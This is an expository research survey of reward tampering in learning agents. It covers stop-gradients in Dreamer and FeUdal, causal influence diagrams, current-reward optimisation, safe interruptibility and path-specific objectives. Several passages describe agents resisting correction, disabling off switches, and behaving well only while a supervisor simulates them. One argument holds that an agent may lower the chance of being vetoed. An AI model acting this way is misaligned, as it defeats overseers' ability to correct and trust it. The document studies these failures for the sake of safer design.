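*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) trains the target instead of freezing it, using a separate loss that teaches it to represent the states well. As the target learns, its representations move further apart, which makes the predictor's task harder and the exploration signal richer. The reward function therefore changes throughout training, but the target's loss does not measure the policy's reward.

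### Goals set by another module

In a hierarchical agent, one module can set another's reward directly. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of such agents, traces the idea to a 1993 proposal by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton, in which managers set subgoals and workers learn to achieve them. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a neural network with two modules, the Manager and the Worker.

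The Manager converts each observation into an internal state s_t and outputs a goal g_t, which is a direction in the space of those states. The Worker chooses the actual moves. It earns an intrinsic reward for shifting the state in the directions that the Manager set over the last c steps, with c = 10 in the experiments:

intrinsic reward = (1/c) · Σ_i cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i})

The cosine is 1 if the state moved exactly in the goal's direction and −1 if it moved the opposite way. The Worker also receives the environment's reward, and a weight sets the balance between the two.

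No gradient passes from the Worker into the goals. The Manager learns only from the environment's reward: when the return is better than expected, its update turns the goal towards the direction in which the state actually moved. Vezhnevets and colleagues blocked the Worker's gradients because they were concerned that these would turn the goals into internal signals with no meaning as directions, not because they were worried about self-reward.

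A second block, inside the Manager's update, prevents a problem more like the reward leak. The Manager's own network computes the states, so a gradient through them could change how they are represented until any movement counted as movement towards the goal. The cosine similarity would rise, but the goals would give the Worker no useful guidance. The update therefore ignores how the states depend on the Manager's parameters, which "avoids trivial solutions".

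The paper tested a "non-Feudal" version without the block between the modules, which kept the same architecture but trained the goals with gradients from the Worker. It learned something but performed significantly worse. However, it also dropped the intrinsic reward, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. Two variants that kept the reward for following goals, one with a standard learning rule for the Manager and one with fixed destinations instead of directions, also did significantly worse. These results support the whole design but give little evidence of how much blocking the gradient contributed.

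The separation is also incomplete. Both modules share the layers that process the image, and the Manager computes its states from the output of those layers. If the Worker's loss trains the shared layers, it shifts the space in which the intrinsic reward measures direction. The Worker also trains a linear map that converts the goals into a form it can use. The map has no constant term, because the Worker could otherwise learn to produce the same signal for every goal and so ignore the Manager.

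### Reward predictors in the Dreamer agents

The first Dreamer needed a block on the parameters because its actor learned by backpropagating through the reward predictor. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, give three updates, each with its own parameters:

```
1. world model, including the reward predictor:
   fit recorded observations and rewards
2. actor:
   follow the gradient of estimated value
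   back through imagined rewards, states and actions
3. critic:
   fit the value estimates, with the gradient stopped at the target
```

The world model stays fixed during the second and third updates, so the actor's gradient passes through the reward predictor without changing it, as in R(ŝ; sg(θ)). The agent then acts in the environment and adds the real rewards to its data, so the next round of world-model training can correct the predictor's mistakes.

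*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second version, keeps the world model fixed in the same way and states that gradients from the actor and critic therefore don't affect the representations they both use. This closes the shared-encoder leak. The third version also trains the critic on replayed experience, so the critic depends partly on data from outside the imagined trajectories. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* gives this added loss a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the loss on imagined trajectories. The mathematics makes the reason for fixing the world model clear, but the main comparisons in *Dream to Control* don't measure what would happen if the actor's gradient could change the reward predictor. They vary the planning horizon and the way the world model learns its representations.

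Dreamer 4, the most recent version that Murphy lists, has three training phases. First, the world model learns to predict video. Then the policy and reward heads learn from recorded actions and rewards while the video training continues. In the last phase, the training in imagination described earlier, Hafner and colleagues freeze the shared network and update only the policy and value heads.

The policy in Dreamer 4 no longer learns from the gradient of the reward. Its training rule uses only whether an action turned out better or worse than the critic expected, not by how much. Multiplying every reward and value by ten would not change which actions count as better or worse, so inflating the reward uniformly would not affect this part of the update. Inflating it selectively, as with the rock weight, still could. A penalty also keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of itself from the second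 phase, when it was imitating recorded play.

Dreamer 4 also restricts the forward pass. The network receives the agent's task through special inputs, which also feed the policy and reward heads. These inputs can use information from the rest of the network, but none flows back, so the task influences the world model's predictions only through the agent's actions. Hafner and colleagues call this crucial for avoiding causal confusion. Without this restriction, a network trained on recordings of people looking for diamonds could learn that the task "find a diamond" makes diamonds appear. Its forecasts would then be too optimistic, and a stop-gradient wouldn't help, because the error would come from ordinary training on real data.

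Training in separate phases has a drawback. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play and then, as Murphy points out, trained its policy purely in imagination, without mixing in real data. The policy cannot alter the reward head during that phase, but no new real rewards arrive to correct the head's mistakes.

In the robot-training method of Amigo and colleagues, a simulator generates the trajectory, and the learned world model supplies only the gradients for the backward pass. The world model learns from recorded transitions, and the critic learns from the simulator's samples. Optimistic predictions by the world model cannot raise the score, because the score is not calculated from them. An inaccurate world model can still give the policy misleading gradients, but the next simulated trajectory will show the result. On its benchmark tasks, the method needed fewer than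 4 million samples, less than a tenth of what the common algorithm PPO required.

### Letting the gradient through on purpose

Some agents learn their reward function by sending the planner's gradient into it. *Value Iteration Networks* (2016) builds a planning procedure out of neural-network layers. For a robot on a grid, one part of the network converts the map into a "reward image" that assigns a reward to each cell. The planning layers combine this image with the current estimate of each cell's value, compute a value for every action and keep the highest. They repeat this K times, which spreads information about distant rewards across the map. The network then uses the resulting values to choose an action.

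Every step is differentiable, so errors in the chosen action flow back through the whole plan into the part that produces the rewards. The leak would be at its worst if the objective were the planning score J, but the loss instead measures how well the network's actions match those in expert trajectories, as *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) explains. Adding 100 to every cell's reward raises the value of every action equally, so the chosen action and the loss stay the same. Training changes the reward image only if the new plan agrees better with the expert.

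A planner can match an expert's moves on the training maps even if its learned rewards differ from the ones the expert cared about. This training also requires someone to provide the expert's moves, often by running a conventional search algorithm. *Value Propagation Networks* (2018) modifies the planning layers so that they can be trained by reinforcement learning, using rewards from the environment instead of an expert.

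Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, go further and train both the world model and the reward model for expected return. Their method has two loops. The inner loop trains an action-value function, which estimates the return from each action, to be consistent with the learned model. The outer loop asks how a small change in the model would alter those values, the resulting policy and finally the return:

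model parameters → action values → policy → real return

The gradient flows backward through this whole chain and changes the model's parameters, including those that set its rewards. The return at the end comes from the true reward function and the true environment, so raising a learned reward increases that return only if it leads to actions that earn more real reward. If the outer loop used learned rewards instead, the leak would reappear.

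The learned rewards can still end up far from the truth. The paper gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions in each:

| State and action | True reward | Reward in the trained model | Long-run value under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0, action 0 | −0.45 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| State 0, action 1 | −0.10 | −1.64 | 0.06 |
| State 1, action 0 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 1.89 |
| State 1, action 1 | 0.50 | −1.04 | 0.66 |

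The second row shows how the values can agree. In the real environment, this action almost always leaves the agent in state 0. The trained model predicts that it always leads to state 1, where the best action has a value of 1.89. With later values discounted by 0.9, the false reward offsets the false prediction: −1.64 + 0.9 × 1.89 ≈ 0.06. The agent makes the right decisions, but its reward model would mislead anyone trying to infer the agent's goals.

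Nikishin and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage. Their method lets a model that is too small to represent its environment accurately use its limited capacity for whatever affects decisions, and in such cases it outperformed training for accurate prediction. Some of the resulting models predicted the environment worse than a random model did, yet still produced useful values. The method is unsuitable for an engineer who wants the reward parameters to keep a fixed meaning, even when the agent performs well. The weight tiles in the gridworld also show that the real return is only as trustworthy as the mechanism that produces it.

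### A cost function that never learns

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an architecture for more general agents in which the reward is permanently frozen. The agent uses a world model to predict the results of its actions and looks for the actions with the lowest cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. The total cost has two parts. The designers build in the *intrinsic cost*, which measures things like pain or hunger. The *trainable critic* learns from the agent's memory to predict future intrinsic cost, as a value function would. Gradients can flow through both parts to the actions, but learning cannot change the intrinsic cost. LeCun wants it immutable so that the agent's behaviour doesn't drift towards something harmful.

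The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of several terms, and a separate module, the configurator, can adjust the weights to suit the task. The total can therefore change even if every term is frozen. In the rocks-and-diamonds example, the intended reward function and the wrong one differed only in their weights.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has raised a more basic objection, that keeping the intrinsic cost fixed does not determine what the agent learns to pursue. A learned critic evaluates everything beyond the few steps that the agent imagines. Suppose the intrinsic cost falls whenever a robot's battery charges. The critic might come to favour a full battery, the room with the charger, or the low cost reading itself, and all three would fit the same experience.

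## Does an agent with a blocked gradient still have a reason to tamper?

An agent with a blocked gradient can still have a reason to tamper. Blocking the gradient keeps training from changing the reward parameters θ inside the computation, but the planner's highest-scoring plan may still begin by moving to the weight tile. That depends on which reward function scores the plan. If the planner scores each imagined state with the reward function that will be in force when the agent gets there, changing that function early raises the plan's score. If it scores every state with the present reward function, tampering usually doesn't help, although some agents built this way have a reason to resist correction.

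### Reading a reason from a diagram

Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. This defines a "reason" without requiring a guess about what the agent thinks. They look for such goals in a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means X may directly affect Y. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

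In the gridworld, the agent's first action A₁ can affect the next state S₂ and, because the weights are tiles on the floor, the next reward parameters θ₂. Three of the paths from that action to a reward are:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃

A₁ → θ₂ → R₂

An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of solid arrows from a decision to a reward. Designers want the agent to earn its reward along the first two paths, by changing the state. The third path runs through the reward parameters, and Everitt and colleagues use it to derive their Claim 1, that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function.

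The "may" is needed because an arrow only allows an effect, and the later variable's actual probabilities might not depend on the earlier variable at all. A missing path therefore rules out an instrumental goal, but the presence of a path isn't enough to establish one.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate the test for an incentive to control a variable X. An optimal agent has this incentive if its expected return would change when X took the value it would have had under a different action, with the chosen action's other effects left alone. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) frames the same test as whether it would matter to the agent how it influenced X, if it could choose that separately from its influence on everything else. The tamperer that earns 2 per step from one diamond and one rock would earn 0 if its rock weight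 were set back to −1, as if it had never touched the tile, so it has an incentive to control the weight.

### Scoring the future with the present reward function

At time step k, with m the last step, a standard agent picks the plan with the highest expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; θ_m)

*Current-reward optimisation* replaces every future set of reward parameters with the present one:

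R(S_{k+1}; θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; θ_k) + … + R(S_m; θ_k)

The present parameters θ_k were set before the agent chose its action, so no action it takes now can affect them. There is no longer a path from the action through θ to the reward.

Suppose the current weights are the intended ones, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and 10 steps of reward remain. An honest plan delivers a diamond immediately. A tampering plan uses the first 2 steps to change the rock weight from −1 to +1, then keeps a diamond and a rock in the goal area for the other 8.

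| Plan | Scored by the weights in force at each step | Scored by the present weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Flip the rock weight, then deliver both | 8 × 2 = 16 | 8 × 0 = 0 |

The world model predicts the same events in both columns. It may even correctly predict that the weight will flip, but under current-reward optimisation the agent gets no credit for the flip.

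Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem, while designing agents that can edit their own source code. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. A utility function rates outcomes, and a sum of rewards is one example. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) quotes a later paper in which Schmidhuber requires any change to the utility function to be proved useful according to the present function rather than the new one. Hibbard himself shows that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain in value will never modify itself.

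Daniel Dewey and, separately, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring also discussed the method in 2011. Dewey proposed agents that maximise a utility function over their whole history of observations and actions. Orseau and Ring modelled agents whose actions can replace their own program.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) combines these lines of work. It models an agent that can make any change to itself at any time, which is more than a real agent could do, and examines which changes the agent would choose. The choice depends on which utility function the agent uses to judge the future and which policy it expects to follow then.

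| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act on | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | either policy | seeks it | lives only to keep its false rewards |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent | damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | its present utility function | its future policy | avoids harmful changes | resists correction |

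One example is a chess program that plays by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that sets the program's utility function to 1 for every outcome. Entering this command is optimal for the hedonistic agent, since every later position will then have a utility of 1. The realistic agent doesn't enter it, because it judges the future by its present utility function, which still values winning, and its later self would play worse chess with nothing to gain from winning.

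The theorem for realistic agents is stronger than Hibbard's. He showed that some optimal policy refrains from self-modification, which is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt, Filan and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes only harmless changes, even when the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. The theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches. It also doesn't cover hacking the chessboard program to report false wins, which changes the input to the utility function but not the function itself.

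### Two ways of expecting one's own future actions

An agent that always uses its present reward function can still reverse its choices when that function changes. If θ favours rocks today and diamonds tomorrow, the agent will carry rocks into the goal area and later push them out. Economists and decision theorists call this time inconsistency, and Everitt and colleagues describe two ways for an agent to handle it.

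A *TI-considering* agent (TI means time inconsistency) foresees that a changed reward function will change what it does later. It corresponds to the realistic agent of 2016. A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will choose all its later actions using its present reward function. This assumption is wrong whenever θ changes, because the agent will plan with the new θ at the next step. Both agents score the future with θ_k and differ only in how they predict their later actions.

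They differ sharply in the gridworld. The reward weights start out wrong, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds, and the user who will correct them stands on the direct route to the objects. Suppose the agent has time to deliver one object, and that 10 steps of reward remain if it takes the direct route and 8 if it walks around the user.

| Route | TI-considering agent's forecast | Score by the present weights | TI-ignoring agent's forecast | Score by the present weights |
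|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the user | its corrected later self delivers a diamond | −10 | it delivers a rock | 10 |
| Round the user | it delivers a rock | 8 | it delivers a rock | 8 |

The TI-considering agent walks round the user, avoids the weight tiles and gathers rocks for the rest of the game, which is a failure by the designers' standards. The TI-ignoring agent takes the direct route because it is shorter. The user corrects its weights on the way, and it then gathers diamonds as intended.

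The agent behaves well here partly because of where the user is standing. If the user were 2 steps off the direct route, the same reasoning would take the agent straight to the rocks, since it has no more reason to seek a correction than to avoid one. It would be corrected only if someone brought the correction to it.

The diagram for the TI-considering agent contains the path

A₁ → θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R(S₃; θ₁)

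The agent's first action affects the next reward parameters, θ₂. These determine its next action, which affects a state that the current reward function will score. The agent cares about θ₂ only because it affects what the agent will do later. The TI-ignoring agent's diagram has no such path, because in its plan the next action depends on θ₁, not θ₂.

### The assumptions behind the claims

Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions before they can say more than this, each of which removes some arrows from the diagram.

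The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if others can read the reward function. For example, an agent negotiating with someone who inspects its code might rewrite its reward function to show that it is inclined to cooperate, because the rewrite itself changes how the other party behaves.

The reward parameters must be *uninformative*, meaning that observing them teaches the agent nothing about how the world will change. If a user would respond to a tampered reward function in a way that reveals something useful, a TI-considering agent could tamper to see the response. A TI-ignoring agent couldn't gain anything this way, because it plans as if its later selves will never look at the new parameters.

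The reward function must also be *state-based*, which means that the present reward function scores a future moment by the state of the world alone and not by the reward parameters at that moment. A reward network that takes the whole gridworld screen as input could easily break this rule. The weight tiles are on the screen along with the diamonds, and training might leave the network giving slightly more reward for some tile settings than for others. Every agent that used this network would then have a direct reason to change the tiles to those settings.

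With these in hand, the two remaining claims are:

- **Claim 2.** If the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the only instrumental goal that a TI-considering agent may have towards it is to preserve it.
- **Claim 3.** If the reward function is private and state-based, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence it.

"Preserve" has a loose meaning in Claim 2. The agent needs a later self whose best policies are also best under the present reward function, but the weights themselves can change. Multiplying both by ten, for example, would be acceptable.

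Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions will often hold only in part. The assumptions are useful because they give a designer a list of things to check that are easy to miss without a careful causal model. Everitt and colleagues don't favour either design. TI-considering agents protect their reward function against accidents, whereas people can change the reward function of a TI-ignoring agent. TI-ignoring agents can also be simpler to program, since they don't have to predict how a new θ would alter their behaviour.

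The choice looks easier when an agent's reward function is still likely to be wrong. Everitt, Filan and colleagues list ways the realistic agent may use its foresight. It will resist designers who try to repair a badly specified utility function. If it is supposed to learn its goal over time, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning. It may also switch off its exploration, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

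Clark (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Veto Variable* without relying on a reward function. If a capable agent regards its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in being overruled, it does worse by that goal the more likely people are to overrule it. An agent that cares about human welfare has reason not to kill its overseers, but it can still make a veto less likely without hurting anyone. And if its goal adds up welfare across a population, harm to the few people who hold the veto counts for little, since 10 overseers in a population of a million make up only a hundred-thousandth of the total. Clark concedes that nobody knows how common settled goals are in practice. An agent can have reason to defer instead if it is uncertain about its objective or expects its overseers to catch its mistakes.

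Clark's argument does not apply to a TI-ignoring agent, but for a different reason. The agent may be quite certain of its goal, but it never computes the loss that a future correction would cause.

### Where a stop-gradient fits

These results are not stated in terms of gradients. Everitt and colleagues' pseudocode for the TI-ignoring agent goes through the possible policies one at a time, predicts the states each would lead to, scores those states with the current θ and returns the best policy. Current-reward optimisation specifies what the agent maximises, whereas a stop-gradient restricts which parameters a training step may change.

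One common design combines the stop-gradient with the current-reward objective. The planner's score is the sum of R(ŝ_t; sg(θ)) over the predicted states, where θ is the present weights. The forward calculation is exactly the current-reward objective, and the stop-gradient prevents the planner's training from editing θ while pursuing that objective. Without the stop-gradient, the objective would still give no credit for stepping on tiles, but training could edit θ through the gradient.

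Plenty of agents get their imagined rewards in another way:

```
# A: score the predicted states with the present weights
states = imagine_states(world_model, plan)
score  = sum of R(s; θ_now) over states

# B: add up the reward signal that the world model expects
rewards = imagine_rewards(world_model, plan)
score   = sum of rewards
```

The world model in version B has learned to predict reward from experience. Once its data include a few visits to the rock tile, it can predict that rocks in the goal area will give +1 reward after a visit. In the earlier calculation, it will then score the tampering plan at 16 and the honest plan at 10. The designers can freeze every weight in this reward predictor and place a stop-gradient around it, but the scores will stay the same because neither measure changes the predictor's accurate forecast of the tampered reward. The planner is trained on these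 scores, so it goes to the tile.

Everitt and colleagues' pseudocode for a standard agent has the form of version B, as does Dreamer, whose reward predictor forecasts the environment's reward. In most games this makes no difference, because no move can alter the scoring code. A frozen network trained on human judgements and applied to predicted states belongs to version A, provided the rest of the score does too. If the score includes a value estimate from a critic that learned from the rewards actually received, including tampered ones, the agent again has a reason to tamper.

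An intermediate case shows what the gradient block can do on its own. Because the weight tiles are part of the world, a world model might predict the future weights θ̂_t and score each state with R(ŝ_t; θ̂_t). The slope of the score in the planner's parameters φ then has two parts:

dJ/dφ = Σ_t (∂R/∂ŝ_t) · (dŝ_t/dφ) + Σ_t (∂R/∂θ̂_t) · (dθ̂_t/dφ)

The second sum is the credit for changing the weights by acting. A stop-gradient on θ̂_t deletes it, so a planner that learns only by backpropagation no longer gets a gradient toward changing the weights. But the tampering plan still scores 16, so a planner that compares scores, whether by search or with a method like REINFORCE, will still choose it. Replacing θ̂_t with θ_k changes the score, so it works for any kind of planner.

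### Which learning algorithms ignore interference?

Many agents have no explicit planner to redesign. They learn by trial and error which actions earn reward, and whether they behave like TI-considering or TI-ignoring agents depends on details of the update rule. The evidence for this comes from a related problem, in which people interrupt the agent and override its actions instead of changing its reward. The two problems are alike for an agent that plans ahead, because in both someone else will change what it does later.

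*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) starts with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for more reward, carry boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot's experience therefore suggests that outdoor work yields little reward, but nobody wants it to learn this. To avoid the problem, the paper treats an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy rather than as an event in the world. A learning algorithm is *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if there were no further interruptions.

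Two classic algorithms come out on opposite sides. Both keep a table Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s, and both nudge each entry towards a target after every step. With r for the reward just received, s′ for the next state and γ for the discount on later rewards, the targets are:

Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, the action that the agent actually takes next)

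Sarsa's target depends on the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions lower the value of any state where they are frequent. Q-learning's target doesn't depend on what the agent was forced to do next. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives a counterexample with two states. The agent can stay in the first for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to the second and collect 1 per step. With γ = 0.5, these are worth 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 1/0.5 = 2, so it should move. But if interruptions occur only in the second state and force the agent back with no reward at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. An agent that includes interruptions in its value estimates therefore stays in the first state. A small change fixes this in Sarsa: the target is computed with a next action drawn from the agent's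 own policy instead of the action actually taken.

The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions must be random at first and become nearly certain only gradually. Orseau and Armstrong also study an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment but is too demanding for any real computer. They show that an adapted version can be safely interruptible in a slightly weaker sense. They left open whether this also holds for methods that search directly for a good policy.

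Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied that question in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, using a model in which the executed action can differ from the chosen one for any reason. They compared Q-learning, an evolution strategy (which tries variations of a whole policy and keeps whatever earns the most reward), and the two kinds of Sarsa. "Virtual" Sarsa is the repaired version, and "empirical" Sarsa uses the actions that were executed.

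One test is about oversight. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and in either place it can complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real run, with a 3-point penalty. In one of the other two tests, the agent can disable its off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky that gives a small reward and makes its later moves erratic.

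| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In simulation | In reality | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | exploits | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | exploits | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes | exploits | yes | no |

In the oversight test, each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy received the most reward by behaving well while the supervisor was simulating it and exploiting the flaw the rest of the time. The supervisor aborted Q-learning and virtual Sarsa every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that these low-scoring agents are preferable because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

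Earlier researchers attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following ("on-policy") or about another one ("off-policy"). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy and still behaves like Q-learning. The difference depends instead on the equation that the algorithm solves in the long run. An algorithm that directly maximises total reward takes every interruption into account, while one whose equation assumes that the agent's chosen actions will be carried out ignores interruptions.

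The last two columns of the table show opposite results, and no algorithm gets both right. An agent that ignores interference with its later actions does so whether the interference comes from a supervisor or a bottle of whisky. The ignorant agent of 2016 had the same weakness, because its indifference to being changed also made it indifferent to damaging itself. A designer can sometimes separate the two cases by hand. If the designer treats the whisky's effect as part of the environment, so that the agent learns from the action it chose rather than the garbled one it performed, a Q-learning agent learns to leave the bottle alone.

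On this evidence, Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some versions of Sarsa naturally TI-considering. This is only half of what Claim 3 needs, because the r in Q-learning's target is the reward the agent received, computed with the weights in force at the time. An ordinary Q-learning agent that can see the weight tiles in the gridworld will learn that flipping them increases its reward. It becomes a TI-ignoring current-reward agent only if something also replaces r with the present reward function's evaluation of the state.

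### Removing one path from the objective

Substituting θ_k for θ_t is a case of a more general technique. Farquhar and colleagues call parts of the world *delicate* if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Examples include a person's political views and the physical implementation of a reward function. Nobody has to specify the right political views if the agent has no reason to influence them.

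They write Z for the delicate part of the world and pick a default action, such as doing nothing. A *path-specific objective* then scores each candidate action as follows:

1. Predict how Z would develop if the agent took the default action.
2. Predict everything else as it would develop under the candidate action, but with Z fixed at the values from step 1.
3. Add up the rewards.

The score excludes any effect the candidate action has on Z. In the diagram, this cuts the arrows into Z, so no path leads from the action through Z to a reward. The values for step 1 can come from simulating a trusted policy, from a rule about how Z tends to change, or from leaving Z as it is now. When Z is the reward parameters, leaving them as they are now gives current-reward optimisation.

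The general version doesn't need to assume that Z has no effect on the rest of the world, because step 2 uses Z's fixed values throughout the prediction. In the negotiation example, the agent would predict that the other party responds to the present reward function even if the agent rewrote it, so it would expect to gain nothing by rewriting it.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so. When the person's position is treated as Z and fixed at "on the path", the agent calculates that the short way earns nothing, so it goes the long way. The agent still responds to the person's actual position. When the researchers added a 10% chance of a random action at each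 step, the agent sometimes knocked the person in by accident and then took the short way because the path was clear.

In practice, the calculation needs a causal model that separates Z from everything else. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't establish the quantity in step 2, because it combines the results of two actions that the agent can't both take. Designers can compute it with a simulator if they trust the simulator's assumptions.

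A harder limit is that an agent may influence something even when it has no reason to. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with simulated recommender systems that learn to predict which articles users will click on. In the simulation, people grow more interested in whatever they see, so a system can raise its score by making their tastes more predictable. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. They did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they keep showing people the same topics.

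Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if Z is *stable*, meaning that ordinary behaviour not aimed at influencing Z is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for reward function implementations, which engineers can isolate from the rest of the system. They also acknowledge that stability is hard to prove and that earlier proposals, including current-reward optimisation, relied on it implicitly.

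The gridworld's reward function is not stable in this sense. Suppose the weights are correct and the rock tile lies on the shortest route to the diamond. A TI-considering agent would go around the tile. A TI-ignoring agent treats it as ordinary floor, so it takes the shortest route and flips the rock weight to +1. At the next step, its current reward function includes the new weight, and it starts collecting rocks.

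## Can training still find ways to change the reward through the world?

Yes, training can still change the reward if the reward parameters θ depend on what the agent does. In the last gridworld example, an agent with no reason to touch the rock tile walked over it anyway and changed its own reward, and the same can happen over many training updates. A stop-gradient removes the credit the planner would get for influencing θ, but θ can still change. That credit can also be restored by parts of training that don't use the blocked gradient, such as trial-and-error learning over long episodes or a second process that copies the best-scoring learners.

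### Two terms in one derivative

Suppose an assistant writes reports that are a pages long. Its reward function gives θ points per page and subtracts a²/2 for the reader's time:

J(a, θ) = θa − a²/2

The reward function keeps learning from readers' ratings. Readers who receive longer reports come to expect them, so θ starts at 1 and rises with a:

θ(a) = 1 + a/4

The total slope of the score in a then has two terms:

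dJ/da = ∂J/∂a + (∂J/∂θ) · (dθ/da) = (θ − a) + a/4

The term θ − a is the effect of writing more while the points per page stay the same. The term a/4 is the gain from making each page worth more. A stop-gradient on θ removes only a/4, so training with the block settles where a = θ, at a = 4/3. Without the block, training follows the full slope, 1 − a/2, and settles at a = 2.

| Training | Length a | Points per page θ | Score J | Same report scored at θ = 1 |
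|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ cannot respond | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| θ responds, its gradient is blocked | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| θ responds, full gradient | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The block lowers the score from 1 to 0.89. But by the original standard, θ = 1, the two-page report produced without the block is worth nothing, while the 1.33-page report produced with it is worth almost as much as the best one. With the block, θ still moves two-thirds as far as it does without it, because readers get used to the reports they receive and training follows their new ratings.

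If the planner and the readers take turns, the drift happens in steps. At θ = 1, the best length is 1 page. Ratings of that report move θ to 1.25, so the best length becomes 1.25 pages. Ratings of the new report then move θ to 1.3125, and θ continues towards 4/3. The reward snapshot described earlier alternates in the same way, so it doesn't prevent this drift either.

We can't tell from the formula whether the drift is harmful. Readers may have found that longer reports are useful, in which case Everitt and colleagues wouldn't call the drift tampering.

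### Predictions that change what they predict

Machine-learning researchers study the same structure under the name *performative prediction*. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a customer more interest because it predicts a high risk of default, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that result from using the first, with those data held fixed. It calls a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce. In the assistant example, the stable length is 4/3 and the optimal length is 2.

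Perdomo and colleagues compare the two with a biased coin whose bias responds to the forecast. In a simplified form, the forecast for heads is 0.5 + a, and the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εa, where ε is the strength of the response. With squared error as the loss, the two solutions are

stable: a = μ/(1 − ε)

optimal: a = μ/(1 − 2ε)

When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the stable forecast is 76.7%, and the coin then lands heads 76.7% of the time. The optimal forecast is 90%, although the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower, 0.170 instead of 0.179, because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the error by more than the inaccuracy raises it. With μ = 1 and ε = 1/4, the two formulas also give the assistant's solutions.

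How much the block achieves depends on how strongly the world responds. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, restates Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem. If the loss is smooth and curved enough and the response is weak enough, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, and the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor each round. In the assistant's case this factor is 1/4. A second theorem shows that the stable and optimal points lie close together when the response is weak, so the block makes little difference. With ε = 0.6, blocked training settles at 2.5 pages, while full optimisation would lengthen the reports forever. With ε of 1 or more, even blocked training never settles, because each added page raises θ by at least enough to justify another.

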